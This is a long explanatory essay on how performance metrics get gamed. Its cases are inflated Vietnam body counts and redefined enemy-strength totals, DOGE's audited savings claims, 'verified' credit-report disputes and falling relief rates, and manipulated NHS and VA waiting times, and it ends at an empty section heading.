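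Counting enemy dead made some sense in Vietnam, a war without a front line. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Performance Measurement in Military Operations*, quote Robert McNamara's later defense that "things you can count, you ought to count", which in his view included deaths in a war of attrition. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, reports that MACV, the US command in Vietnam, had more than 180 metrics, and argues that its commander, General William Westmoreland, knew the body count's limits. Askonas thinks the serious problems were in the field.

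### How officers inflated the body count

MACV judged officers by the body counts they themselves reported. Moïse writes that a low count hurt an officer's chances of promotion, and that officers commonly counted civilians who had died in the crossfire or invented a number. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led American forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, remembered callers asking for a body count over the radio after a battle. If he said he didn't know, they told him to make one up, and eventually he would say 250 to get rid of them.

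Short tours of duty added to the temptation. Askonas points out that officers generally held a field command for six or twelve months, while winning support for a government takes much longer. An officer who wanted to impress his superiors before he left could more easily raise the body count. Blanken and Lepore contrast this with the Second World War, when most American soldiers were draftees who had to serve until it ended, so the way to get home was to win. In Vietnam a draftee went home after a year however the war was going, and a career officer had a year to earn medals and a promotion. Westmoreland even issued a special commendation to a brigade that claimed 128 enemy dead at My Lai. The dead were civilians, killed in what became known as the My Lai massacre.

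Many generals later criticized the count. In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired general turned political scientist, sent an anonymous questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam. According to Jones (2026), 64% completed it, and 61% of those said that body counts were "often inflated". Even if every general who did not reply disagreed, that would still be 39% of the whole group. Of those who replied, 55% also called the kill ratio, which compares enemy deaths with one's own, a misleading way to estimate progress. These men had little reason to exaggerate a failing of their own army. But their answers do not show how large the inflation was, and a general could not have checked most of the reports he received.

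A better check is to compare the body count with a figure that should rise with it but is harder to invent, such as the number of captured weapons. An officer has to produce the rifle, and Moïse considers weapons figures much more reliable than those for enemy losses. In Operation Speedy Express, the 9th Division under Major General Julian Ewell reported 10,899 enemy dead and 2,579 captured, but only 748 weapons, or about one for every 15 dead. Some gap is normal, because survivors carry rifles away and not every guerrilla has one. But this seems unlikely to explain so large a difference, and an Army inspector general later estimated that the operation had caused 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. The officials in charge of pacification were furious because the operation had undone years of their work, Askonas reports, but the army promoted Ewell.

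### A total that was roughly right and still misled

Moïse thinks that, despite all the false reporting, the figure for total enemy losses was not far too high. He reasons that fewer than half of communist soldiers' deaths happened where American or South Vietnamese troops could see and count the bodies. Bombs and shells killed men in places that nobody inspected afterward, disease killed others, and retreating units took their dead with them. He judges that these uncounted deaths at least roughly balanced the false ones. Askonas similarly concludes that the body count was probably off by no more than 15 or 20%.

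Moïse and Askonas agree more on the result than on the reasons for it. Moïse says that troops could seldom inspect the areas they had bombed or shelled. Askonas says that bombing and artillery supplied the largest share of the body count, and that the assessments of these strikes were cautious. They can hardly both be right about how the errors canceled, so their agreement is weaker support for the result than it first appears. Neither gives a calculation that would settle the matter.

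Suppose, though, that they are right about the total. In one month 1,000 enemy soldiers die, 400 of them where troops can count the bodies, and officers report those 400 plus 600 who were civilians or never existed. The total is correct, but a commander who ranks his units by their reported counts will reward the officers who inflated them the most. An artillery battery that killed 200 men in a forest, where nobody could count the bodies, will get no credit. As with the hamlet ratings, the trend is reliable only if the errors stay the same from month to month. An unrecorded enemy death also doesn't make up for the killing of a civilian whom soldiers reported as a guerrilla.

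Askonas argues that American commanders' larger mistake was to greatly underestimate how many losses the enemy would accept, and how well he could limit them by choosing when to fight. In the earlier example, the enemy lost 10,000 men a month and found 8,000 replacements. If he could in fact find 12,000, his army would grow by 2,000 a month instead of shrinking by 2,000, even though the count of losses was accurate. A better body count would not have revealed this. MACV needed to know what the North Vietnamese leadership was willing to endure, which is much harder to measure.

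Judging people by a number can also change their behavior for the worse, even when the number is accurate. In 1964 American advisers began judging the South Vietnamese coastal patrol by how many fishing boats it searched for weapons each month. According to Moïse, one of the patrol's commanders recalled that its vessels then concentrated on crowded fishing grounds, where they could search many boats quickly, and spent less time where they were more likely to meet the enemy.

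Blanken and Lepore make the same point with a small model. An officer in the field knows whether the enemy is weak or strong, and headquarters does not. He should attack a weak enemy directly and a strong one indirectly. Headquarters rewards him according to this metric:

| Enemy | Score for a direct attack | Score for an indirect attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 1 |
| Strong | 2 | 1 |

An officer who wants the highest score attacks a weak enemy indirectly and a strong one directly, the wrong choice in both cases. The metric therefore creates the worst possible incentives, but it is perfectly informative about the enemy's strength, because headquarters always sees a 1 when the enemy is weak and a 2 when it is strong. A metric that gives 1 for the right attack and 0 for the wrong one would lead the officer to choose correctly every time, but headquarters would then always see a 1 and learn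 nothing about the enemy.

The model may also explain why headquarters can be too optimistic even when nobody lies to it. If officers care only about the score, but headquarters thinks they may be pursuing the real goal, headquarters will read a good score as better news than it is. This result depends on simplifying assumptions, for instance that better conditions in the field always raise both the score and the outcome. Still, it fits a command that promoted officers for body counts and thought of them as professionals trying to win a war.

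### Making the enemy smaller by leaving people out

If attrition was working, the enemy's army should have been getting smaller. MACV tracked its size in the order of battle, a document listing enemy units and their estimated strength. Changes in the estimates sometimes reflected MACV's decisions more than changes in the enemy's forces. General Paul Harkins, Westmoreland's predecessor, tried to keep upward revisions small. A month after he left in June 1964, MACV raised the figures substantially, and the American ambassador explained to Washington that they now included units whose existence intelligence officers had suspected for years. The enemy was also growing quickly, so even the new figures were too low.

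In January 1966 the order of battle had four categories. Moïse gives the figures as 79,600 regular combat troops, 16,911 support troops, 103,573 irregulars and 39,175 "political" personnel, meaning Communist Party members and the people who administered areas under communist control. The irregulars included full-time village guerrillas and part-time militias. The figure for regular troops was based on real intelligence work, but the irregular and political figures had so little evidence behind them that Moïse says they hardly deserved to be called guesses. MACV still printed them to the last digit. The political figure did not change until October 1967, and the irregular figure changed only once, in May 1966, when it rose to 112,760.

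By May 1967, MACV's intelligence chief, Major General Joseph McChristian, had prepared better estimates. They roughly doubled the political count and raised the count of guerrillas and militia by more than half. Applied to the figures above, this would have added at least 95,000 people to the total MACV had been giving to the press. Westmoreland worried about how reporters, Congress and the president would react, so he blocked the change and ordered another review.

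That summer the CIA pressed for higher numbers at a series of conferences. MACV's analysts argued for figures they thought were too low, and one of them later described this in an article called "Being Ordered to Lie". Even so, the lowest estimates they could defend were adding up to well over 400,000. Their new chief, Brigadier General Phillip Davidson, told his officers that headquarters "will not accept a figure in excess of the current strength figure" reported in the press. Westmoreland and his deputy, General Creighton Abrams, then suggested dropping the militias from the total.

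| Total | Who counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Order of battle, January 1966 | All four categories | 239,259 |
| Figure in the press, summer 1967 | All four categories | 297,000 |
| Lowest defensible estimate, summer 1967 | All four categories | well over 400,000 |
| Order of battle, September 1967 | All four categories | 295,840 |
| Order of battle, October 1967 | No militias or political personnel | 235,852 |

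Enemy strength appeared to fall by about 60,000 people, or a fifth, between September and October. Removing the political category accounts for 39,175 of them. The rest is the net effect of removing the militias and significantly raising the figures for guerrillas and support troops. The total therefore fell in the same month that MACV admitted there were more guerrillas than it had thought.

The new definition is defensible. Party clerks and part-time village guards are not soldiers in the usual sense, and it is reasonable to leave out a number that nobody can estimate properly. But MACV should then have recalculated September's total under the new definition, so that readers could compare the two months. Officials took a similar precaution when they revised the hamlet ratings and ran both versions side by side. It also counts against Westmoreland and Abrams that they gave the likely press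 reaction as their reason for dropping the militias. Westmoreland denied deliberate deception, and in 1982 he sued the broadcaster CBS for $120 million over a documentary that, he said, accused him of conspiring to distort intelligence.

The pressure also affected the categories that MACV still counted. In August 1967 Davidson told his officers that the figures for combat strength, especially for guerrillas, must show a steady downward trend, because he was convinced that this was the truth. At the end of January 1968, when the communists launched their Tet Offensive, the order of battle showed 55,744 North Vietnamese regulars in South Vietnam. Within a month MACV quietly raised its figure for that date to 77,800, and by July it had raised it to 93,501. The figure published at the time of the attack was therefore about 40% below MACV's own later count. Moïse believes that honest figures might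 have led commanders to take the warnings of an offensive more seriously.

A definition can distort a total even when nobody seems to intend it. Until late 1967, MACV's figures for South Vietnamese combat deaths covered only soldiers who died soon after they were hit. Adding those who died of their wounds after reaching medical care raised the 1966 figure from 9,469 to 11,953. The low figures had encouraged Americans to complain that their ally was not doing its share of the fighting.

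### Counting the most that an agency could have spent

Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, call this "creative categorization". They studied how British officials moved spending between categories that made a ministry look good and categories that made it look bad. A minister who has promised to protect a budget has a reason to count as much spending as possible under it, and one who has promised to cut administration has a reason to call administration something else. Once such an incentive appears, figures from before and after are no longer comparable, because any change in them mixes a real change in spending with a change in labels. This is usually legal gaming rather than fraud, because the boundaries of the categories are open to argument.

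"Savings" is one such category. Trump set up DOGE in January 2025, and Elon Musk, who dominated its early months, promised to cut federal spending by $2 trillion, according to CNN's *DOGE claims of saving $110 billion are incorrect and unreliable, watchdog says* (2026). In February, DOGE began listing its claimed savings on a web page called the Wall of Receipts. By the last update, on January 1, 2026, DOGE claimed a total of $215 billion, of which about $110 billion came from the contracts, grants and leases on the list.

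A federal contract usually has a ceiling, the most the government could spend if it took up every option to buy more. The amount the government has committed so far, called the obligation, is often much smaller. DOGE's stated method was to subtract the obligation from the ceiling and call the difference savings. The Washington Examiner's *Has DOGE really saved $55 billion?* explains that this method gives the most a cancellation could have saved, because agencies do not always use their options.

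For example, suppose an agency has committed $30 million on a contract with a $100 million ceiling, and would have committed only $50 million in total. If it cancels now, DOGE's method shows a saving of $70 million, but the agency has avoided only $20 million of spending. If it pays the contractor $5 million to settle the cancellation, the saving falls to $15 million. If it then hires another firm for $12 million to finish the work, the saving falls to $3 million, though the Wall of Receipts would still show $70 million.

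The page also contained errors. In its first week it listed an $8 billion saving on a contract worth $8 million, while linking to a notice with the smaller figure. MPR News' *DOGE released data about federal contract savings. It doesn’t add up* (2025) reports that DOGE corrected the entry within days and said it had always used the right number in its calculations. The total on the page remained at $55 billion. The itemized contracts accounted for about $8.5 billion of that, and the page gave no specific source for the other $46.5 billion.

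### What outside checks of the savings found

The most thorough check is *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress. The auditors matched DOGE's list against official contract records wherever they could. DOGE had listed every contract as terminated, but $27.4 billion of the $61 billion in claimed contract savings came from contracts with no termination on record. That figure may slightly overstate the problem, because one agency had lost so many staff that it never recorded several thousand terminations. DOGE had followed its own stated method for only 27.5% of the contract savings. The auditors also looked closely at 21 contracts, including these five.

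| Contract | DOGE's claimed saving | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Computer support for military clinics | over $1.7 billion | The agency changed nothing, so it saved nothing |
| Air Force base networks | $4 billion | The Air Force lowered the ceiling by $3.75 billion but can raise it again |
| Financial systems for a defense agency | over $28 million | The Air Force later gave the same company a new $27.4 million contract for the same work |
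| Public health registry | $14.7 million | The contract ran its full term, with $141,489 left over |
| Support for COVID-19 testing | none | The agency took back about $50 million |

The last row is a reason not to assume that every error flattered DOGE. GAO wrote that the posted data and the official databases could not by themselves show whether the contract and grant savings were too high or too low. It had better records for leases and was able to reach a total. DOGE claimed $113 million from 264 leases, but its own entries added up to $53.5 million, and 108 of the leases were already on their way to termination before DOGE existed. GAO put the actual savings at $31.8 million, before moving costs and penalties. In one case an agency changed its mind about leaving, but the building's owner refused to withdraw the termination, and the new lease cost over $1.5 million a year more than the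 old one.

Journalists got lower figures for contracts as well. The news site Politico compared the claims for February to July 2025 with federal spending records and could verify about $1.4 billion of a claimed $32.7 billion, or 4%, according to Firstpost. CBS News' *DOGE's "wall of receipts" riddled with inaccuracies and unsubstantiated claims* (2026) reports that the savings from three of the largest claimed cuts were less than 3% of what DOGE had stated. Neither percentage should be applied to the whole $215 billion, because CBS chose very large claims and Politico counted only what it could confirm at the time. Cancelling a contract option that an agency would have used next year will also save real money that today's records do not show.

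Even confirmed savings may not reduce the deficit. Firstpost notes that most of the money stays with the agencies, which must spend it on something else unless Congress takes it back. A voter who hears "savings" probably thinks of lower federal spending, but GAO's definition also includes money freed for a more urgent purpose, which a contracting officer may have in mind.

Futurism's *In the DOGEhouse* reports that the White House told Politico officials had "rigorously scrubbed" the numbers and updated them in real time. DOGE did make corrections. It listed 679 leases in March 2025 and later removed 415 of them, worth about $346 million in claimed savings, because the government no longer planned to end them. CBS News found that DOGE also appears to have deleted 96 contracts worth $124.7 million in claimed savings. DOGE's page carried a warning that its data might not match government databases.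 But DOGE did not answer GAO's questions, so the auditors could not learn why so many entries departed from the stated method. The evidence shows that many claims were wrong or unsupported, but not how many of the errors were deliberate.

The checks have also contained errors. GAO could not verify the method behind 96% of the grant savings, but MeriTalk's *GAO Says DOGE ‘Wall of Receipts’ Contains Inaccurate Savings Estimates* (2026) mistakenly applies that percentage to all of DOGE's claimed savings. Readers can catch this mistake because GAO published separate figures for each category.

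DOGE deserves similar credit for listing individual contracts, since nobody could have found the $8 billion error in a single national total. By the end of March 2025, however, DOGE had removed the details that identified contracts at the US Agency for International Development, which made the list harder to check. GAO could still match 1,864 of that agency's 3,506 contracts to official records, because its staff had downloaded the details before DOGE removed them.

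## Recording a complaint as settled: disputed credit reports

A company that handles complaints usually counts how many it has closed. Managers and regulators tend to treat that count as the number of problems solved, but a company can close a complaint without finding out whether the person who complained was right. American credit reports are a useful example because two teams of researchers have followed hundreds of disputes about them from beginning to end.

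A credit report, which US law calls a "consumer report", lists a person's loans, credit cards, unpaid bills and bankruptcies. Three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, compile the reports. According to the FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015), they keep files on about 200 million people. Roughly 30,000 lenders, debt collectors, public offices and others supply the information. Lenders buy the reports to decide whom to lend to and at what price, often using a credit score, a number that predicts how risky a borrower is. Landlords and employers use them too. The person described in the report is not the bureau's customer and can't take the file to a competitor.

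### How a bureau "verifies" a debt

The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people the right to dispute information in their credit files. Suppose a bank records an unpaid $4,000 loan under the wrong Maria Lopez and sends that entry to a credit bureau. Her credit score drops, so she writes to the bureau to say she never took out the loan.

The bureau turns her letter into a short code, such as the one for "account not his/hers", and sends it to the bank through a shared system called e-OSCAR. A bank employee looks up the account, finds her name and the $4,000, and replies that the information is correct. The bureau marks the debt as verified and closes the dispute.

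Nobody has looked at the loan contract to see who signed it. The bank and the bureau have only confirmed that their records match, which was certain because the bureau got its record from the bank. The hamlet study had the same weakness where an adviser and a student interviewer relied on the same hamlet chief.

Matching records does catch some mistakes. If the bank's file shows $400 and the bureau's shows $4,000, the bank's reply should reveal the difference. It may also reveal that the bureau put a loan in the wrong person's file. This can happen because bureaus will accept a Social Security number that doesn't match if the name, address and other details fit well enough.

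The process can also remove real debts from credit reports. A bureau must delete a disputed entry if the lender does not respond within 30 days, and some lenders change or delete certain entries whenever a customer disputes them, whatever their own records show. So neither a deletion nor a "verified" result proves whether the entry was correct.

In 2013 the bureaus' trade association, the Consumer Data Industry Association, improved e-OSCAR so that lenders could see the documents people send with their disputes. Lenders must now look at these documents before replying. But the lender still judges a complaint about its own records, and documents do not always help. *Credit bureaus are leaving more mistakes on frustrated consumers’ reports*, a ProPublica investigation republished by Daily Kos, describes one such case. Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, lost about 85 points from her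 credit score because of a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. She sent the bureaus documents to prove it, and the loan's account manager agreed that she was not responsible, but the bureaus still refused to remove the debt.

### "Under 1%" and "one in five"

In 2010, the Policy and Economic Research Council (PERC), a private research group, carried out one of the two main studies of how common such errors are. The trade association paid for it. *U.S. Consumer Credit Reports* (Turner, Varghese and Walker, 2011) describes how 2,338 people checked 3,876 reports, with some people checking a report from one bureau and others checking reports from all three. They suspected an error in 19.2% of the reports, but more than a third of those involved only details that can't affect a score, such as an old address.

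People disputed something in 286 reports, and the bureaus changed or deleted 86% of the disputed accounts. PERC compared credit scores before and after the changes. Scores rose by 25 points or more in 36 reports, or 0.93% of all those in the study, and 0.51% moved into a better risk tier, a band of scores that lenders may treat alike. PERC (2011) announced the result under a headline about "less than one percent" of reports having errors that could hurt consumers. The headline was a little too reassuring, because PERC itself notes that a single point can matter if it lifts someone over a lender's cutoff, and 3.1% of the reports gained at least a point.

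Congress ordered the other study from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a government agency that enforces consumer protection law. The FTC recruited 1,001 people, who checked 2,968 reports, usually one from each bureau. It sent extra invitations to people with low scores, because its pilot studies had shown they were less likely to take part and more likely to have errors. A researcher reviewed the reports with each person by phone and drafted a dispute letter for any error that could affect a score. The FTC counted an error as confirmed if the person alleged it and the bureau changed the report in response.

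By this definition, 206 people, or about one in five, had at least one confirmed error. The correction moved 52 people (5%) into a better risk tier, which might have got them a cheaper car loan.

One study gives 0.93% and the other 21%, a 22-fold difference. Most of that difference disappears when the results are set out step by step, using figures from the FTC and from a later comparison, *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies* (Turner, Varghese and colleagues, 2013).

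| What the study counted | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People with at least one report changed after a dispute | FTC | 21% |
| People whose score rose on at least one report | FTC | 12% |
| Reports on which the score rose | FTC | 6.6% |
| Reports on which the score rose by 25 points or more | FTC | 2% |
| Reports on which the score rose by 25 points or more | PERC | 0.93% |

The first four rows come from the same people and disputes. Counting only larger effects, and reports instead of people, lowers the FTC's result from 21% to 2%. The two studies differ only in the last step, by a factor of about two.

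Turner and colleagues think this remaining gap may exist because many people in the PERC study noticed an error but did not dispute it. If they had disputed it and got the same results as those who did, PERC's figure would have been 1.9%. That estimate is probably too high, because most of them said that the error was trivial or that fixing it would lower their score, so their corrections would likely have raised fewer scores.

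The switch from counting people to counting reports is the easiest step to miss. If ten people check three reports each, and two of them each find an error in one report, then 20% of the people have an error but only 2 of the 30 reports (6.7%) do. A bureau that wants to track its own quality should count reports, because the share of people with an error would rise if a fourth bureau opened, even if no existing report got worse. Someone about to apply for a mortgage has more reason to care about the share of people, because lenders often combine all three reports, though combining them may make a large error at one bureau matter less. In the FTC study, 4.1% of people had a score change of 30 points or more on at least one report, but only 1.6% saw their average score across the three bureaus change that much.

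Even careful readers confuse the share of reports with the share of consumers. American Banker's *Credit Report Errors Are Rare, Industry-Funded Study Says* gave PERC's 0.93% as a share of consumers. Turner and colleagues warn against this mistake but make it in their own abstract, which says that 2.2% of the FTC's participants had errors that put them in a worse risk tier. That was the share of reports, and the share of participants was 5%. Others chose the figure that suited them. After the FTC published its results, the bureaus' trade association issued a press release on PR Newswire called *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate*. A handout for Utah legislators, *Comparison of Accuracy Studies of Credit Reports*, replaced the 2.2% with its complement, 97.8%.

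### The bureaus decided which errors counted

More seriously, both studies used the dispute process to decide what was an error. If the bureaus had rejected the disputes of half the people whose reports they changed, the FTC's figure would have dropped from 21% to about 10%, and the reports would have looked more accurate even though more mistakes remained in them.

The FTC knew about this. In its study, 56 people who filed disputes got no changes, and another 109 got only some of the changes they asked for. About a year later, its researchers interviewed 121 people with unresolved disputes. Of these, 37 now accepted that the bureau was right, and 84 still believed at least one entry was wrong. Half of those 84 had decided to give up, most often because they had lost interest or thought the error was unimportant. Forty-nine of the 121 said the bureau had never told them the result, though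 some may have forgotten.

These interviews can't establish who was right, because the FTC relied on people's own accounts and had no independent evidence about the debts. They do show that disputes are often closed without being settled. The follow-up also found that the bureaus' corrections usually lasted. When the researchers checked the corrected reports of 202 people a year later, a deleted entry had returned for only two of them.

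Turner and colleagues suggest measuring one of the missing quantities by adding false entries to the reports that volunteers check and counting how many they notice. If volunteers catch only half of the planted errors, they are probably missing many real ones too. To find out how often bureaus reject valid disputes, somebody would have to examine the disputed debts, including contracts and payment records. Turner and colleagues agree that this would take in-depth auditing, and neither study attempted it.

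### When relief nearly disappeared

People who can't resolve a dispute with a credit bureau can complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. The CFPB forwards the complaint to the credit bureau, and the law requires the credit bureau to review it and report the outcome. An outcome counts as relief if the consumer gets something from it, typically a change to their credit report.

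In January 2022 the CFPB reported that the share of complaints ending in relief had fallen from nearly 25% in 2019 to less than 2% in 2021. According to CFPB (2023), the bureaus had failed to review most complaints because they suspected, without substantiating it, that a third party was involved. They also moved some complaints into their ordinary dispute process without reporting the outcomes to the CFPB, so the 2% may leave out a few people who got corrections. Over the same period the bureaus closed complaints faster, so a manager who tracked only the speed of closure would have thought the service was improving.

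Relief later recovered and then fell again at two of the three bureaus. ProPublica analyzed the CFPB's complaint data and found that Experian gave relief in nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 and in less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to fall in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax's rate stayed mostly steady.

The bureaus told ProPublica that many complaints are illegitimate. They blamed credit-repair companies, which send complaints in bulk and charge people to challenge negative entries. Experian said that some of these companies mislead customers into thinking they can get accurate information removed, and that it investigates all legitimate complaints. It did not answer specific questions about why its relief rate had dropped.

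The bureaus do face a heavier burden. Goodwin's *Credit Reporting* (2026), a law firm's review, reports that credit-reporting complaints to the CFPB rose from about 70,000 a month in January 2023 to more than 460,000 in October 2025. An increase in bad complaints would lower the relief rate even if the bureaus treated honest customers as well as before. If a bureau corrects 2,000 of 10,000 complaints, its rate is 20%. If credit-repair companies then add 56,000 worthless complaints, the rate falls to about 3%, though the same 2,000 people get corrections.

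This is unlikely to explain all of Experian's decline. The example already uses the full increase over almost three years, while Experian's rate fell below 1% within one year. Equifax presumably received many of the same bulk complaints, but its rate did not collapse. This may be because Equifax had agreed to reforms and continuing oversight in a settlement with the CFPB in January 2025, just before the Trump administration took office and began to cut the agency back. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but three companies are too few to prove it.

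A high relief rate would not necessarily be good either, because relief is only a proxy for the outcome that matters, which is accurate reports. A bureau could reach 100% by deleting everything that anyone disputed. That would benefit credit-repair companies, but lenders would lose accurate warnings about people who don't repay.

### The suit against Experian

On January 7, 2025, the CFPB sued Experian over its handling of disputes. The main allegation, according to the agency's case page, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, is that Experian routinely forwarded disputes to the lender and applied whatever answer came back, even when it had evidence that the lender was unreliable. The CFPB also alleges that Experian did not adequately notify people of the results, and that deleted debts reappeared when a new company began to report them.

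Experian (2025) called the suit "completely without merit" and contrary to long-standing precedent, and said it had cooperated with the CFPB in good faith. It later asked the court to dismiss the case as an "attempt to legislate through enforcement", according to Law360. Part of the dispute is therefore about how much a bureau must investigate for itself. The law requires a bureau to send the complaint to the lender, but also to reinvestigate and remove what it cannot verify.

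The case continued after the change of government. In March 2025 a judge refused the CFPB's request to pause it for the agency's new acting director, and in October the court rejected Experian's latest attempt to have claims dismissed as filed too late. As of July 2026, the two sides were still gathering evidence, and no court had decided whether Experian's investigations were good enough.

The CFPB has retreated elsewhere. It dropped six other credit-reporting cases in 2025 and withdrew earlier guidance and proposed rules, and Goodwin expected no new rules in 2026. In August 2026 the agency announced that it would stop publishing people's descriptions of their complaints (Law360, *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*). Outsiders could use those descriptions to compare a complaint with what the company did about it.

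### Testing a closure rate

Readers of a closure or resolution rate should ask who decides that a case is closed and whether that person examines the complainant's facts. In Sheppard's case, examining the facts would have meant finding out who had signed for the $240,000.

An outsider can test a whole company this way by examining the documents behind a random sample of the complaints it rejected. Suppose a company closes 1,000 complaints in a year, upholding 50 and rejecting 950. The outsider examines 100 of the rejected complaints and finds that 20 were justified, which suggests about 190 of the 950 were. Even if all 50 of the company's corrections were deserved, it has fixed only 50 of about 240 real problems, or 21%, while reporting that it closed every case.

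## Meeting a deadline on paper: waiting-time targets in hospitals

Many health care targets are deadlines, like the 30-day limit for answering credit disputes. Health services set them to shorten waits. England's National Health Service (NHS) gave emergency departments four hours to deal with each patient and ambulance crews eight minutes to reach the most urgent calls. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to former service members, set a 14-day goal for appointments. In both countries, staff made some waits look shorter than they were. But waits in England also fell, and the four-hour target seems to have saved lives.

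### Why effort goes to cases near the line

Suppose a doctor in an English emergency department becomes free while three equally ill patients are waiting. One arrived 20 minutes ago, one 3 hours and 50 minutes ago, and one five hours ago. It would seem fairest to start with the patient who has waited longest, but the four-hour target gives the doctor a reason to start with the one who is ten minutes from the deadline. Only that patient can change the hospital's score, because the one who has waited five hours has already missed the deadline and the new arrival has plenty of time left.

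Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this a threshold effect. It also gives good performers a reason to do worse, because a hospital that usually deals with patients in two hours loses nothing if it lets them wait three. Schools judged by their pass rate have a similar reason to concentrate on pupils just below the pass mark.

The government could instead base each hospital's target on the hospital's results from the year before. But then a hospital that did very well would get a harder target, so its managers would have a reason to hold back. Bevan and Hood call this a ratchet effect and note that it was common in Soviet factories, where a wise director beat the plan by 5% but never by 25%.

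English hospital managers had strong reasons to meet waiting-time targets. From 2001 the government published a rating of zero to three stars for each NHS trust (an organization that runs hospitals or other services). A few key targets, mostly for waiting times, counted heavily toward the rating, and managers of trusts that did badly could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood called this system "targets and terror".

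### How trusts met the targets

From 1996, ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. In 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. The government made this a key target for the 2002–03 star ratings, and by the end of that year even the worst service reported nearly 70%.

Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement, a government watchdog, found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Trusts also started the clock at different points. A trust that started it after the dispatcher had written down the address, rather than when the call came in, would look faster without reaching anyone sooner. Trusts also disagreed about which calls were life-threatening, and the share they put in this category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Some trusts allegedly moved ambulance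 depots from the countryside to towns, where crews could reach more people within eight minutes. This would have improved the average but made rural patients wait longer.

Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident they could deal with them within four hours. This helped the hospitals meet the four-hour target, but the waiting ambulances could not answer other calls. Other hospitals brought in extra staff or canceled operations during the period when officials measured performance. A separate target gave hospitals 12 hours to move an emergency patient from a trolley to a bed, and some met it by putting the trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

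In the most harmful case that Bevan and Hood describe, a large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, according to the hospital's incident forms, and the true number was probably higher. An audit of new patients' waiting times would not have revealed this harm, because the figures were accurate.

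### Finding the moved cases in a histogram

Response times normally form a fairly smooth curve, with slightly fewer calls in each successive minute after the most common time. If staff move cases across a deadline, the records contain too many cases just below it and too few just above, a pattern economists call bunching.

A hypothetical ambulance service answers 1,000 urgent calls. It reaches 390 in under five minutes and 40 in eleven minutes or more. The table shows the other 570.

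| Response time in minutes | Calls recorded | Calls expected from the curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 | 121 | 120 | +1 |
| 6 to 7 | 109 | 110 | −1 |
| 7 to 8 | 148 | 100 | +48 |
| 8 to 9 | 42 | 90 | −48 |
| 9 to 10 | 79 | 80 | −1 |
| 10 to 11 | 71 | 70 | +1 |

An analyst estimates the expected counts by leaving out the two rows next to the eight-minute line, which staff may have changed. The other four rows fit a straight line that falls by 10 calls a minute, giving expected counts of 100 and 90 for the omitted rows. The service recorded 48 more calls than expected just below the deadline and 48 fewer just above it. Luck alone would typically change a count of 100 by about 10, so staff probably moved about 48 calls.

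The service reports that it reached 768 of the 1,000 calls in time, or 76.8%, which meets the 75% target. Without the 48 moved calls, it would have reported 72% and missed the target.

The histogram does not show whether the calls moved because crews drove faster or because a clerk changed the times afterwards. To find out, the analyst needs a record that the clerk does not control, such as the vehicle's satellite log. The method can also miss gaming. If the service starts the clock a minute late on every call, the whole curve shifts to the left and stays smooth.

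Inspectors found this kind of spike in the ambulance data, with a sharp drop just after eight minutes. Emergency department waiting times also peaked, at four hours, but the peak was much less pronounced.

### Zero-day waits in Phoenix

In early 2014, a retired VA doctor, Samuel Foote, alleged that as many as 40 veterans had died while waiting for appointments at the VA hospital system in Phoenix, Arizona. Reports of a "secret" waiting list soon followed. The inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, checked a random sample of 226 new patients' first primary care appointments from the 2013 fiscal year. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014) compares the waiting times Phoenix reported for these patients with those the inspector general found.

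| | VA's figures | Inspectors' figures |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 24 days | 115 days |
| Share waiting more than 14 days | 43% | 84% |

Most of the difference arose because a new patient's wait was counted only from when a clerk created an appointment or put the patient on the official electronic waiting list. If the clerk printed out the patient's request and left it in a desk drawer for two months, those two months never appeared in the data. The inspectors noted that at least a quarter of these patients had received some other VA care in Phoenix, for example in the emergency room, so the 115 days were not always spent without any care.

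An existing patient's wait was counted from the "desired date", the day the patient or doctor wanted the appointment, and clerks could manipulate that date directly. Suppose a veteran called on March 1 and wanted to see a doctor as soon as possible, but the first opening was on June 10. The wait was 101 days, but a clerk could record it as zero by entering June 10 as the desired date. Phoenix recorded no wait for 66% of existing patients' primary care appointments. An analyst who looked for bunching only at 14 days could have missed this manipulation, because it reduced the recorded waits to zero.

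The VA Office of Inspector General's final report, *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), describes interviews with 79 employees involved in scheduling. Thirty said they had used the wrong desired date, 28 had made or received the paper printouts, and 11 said they had "fixed" waits of more than 14 days or been told to. About 1,400 veterans were on the official waiting list, and the inspectors found more than 3,500 others who were waiting but not on it.

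The inspectors also looked for harm to patients. They found that 40 people had died while on the official list, but the wait had not necessarily killed them, and some were already seeing a VA specialist. *Statement of Richard J. Griffin* (Griffin, 2014), the acting inspector general's testimony to the Senate, explains that clinical staff reviewed the records of 3,409 patients, 293 of whom had died. They identified 28 cases of clinically significant delay, and six of those patients had died. The inspectors could not conclusively say that delays had caused any of the deaths. This does not clear the hospital, because a delay can contribute to a death without leaving proof in the medical record.

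### How much performance pay mattered

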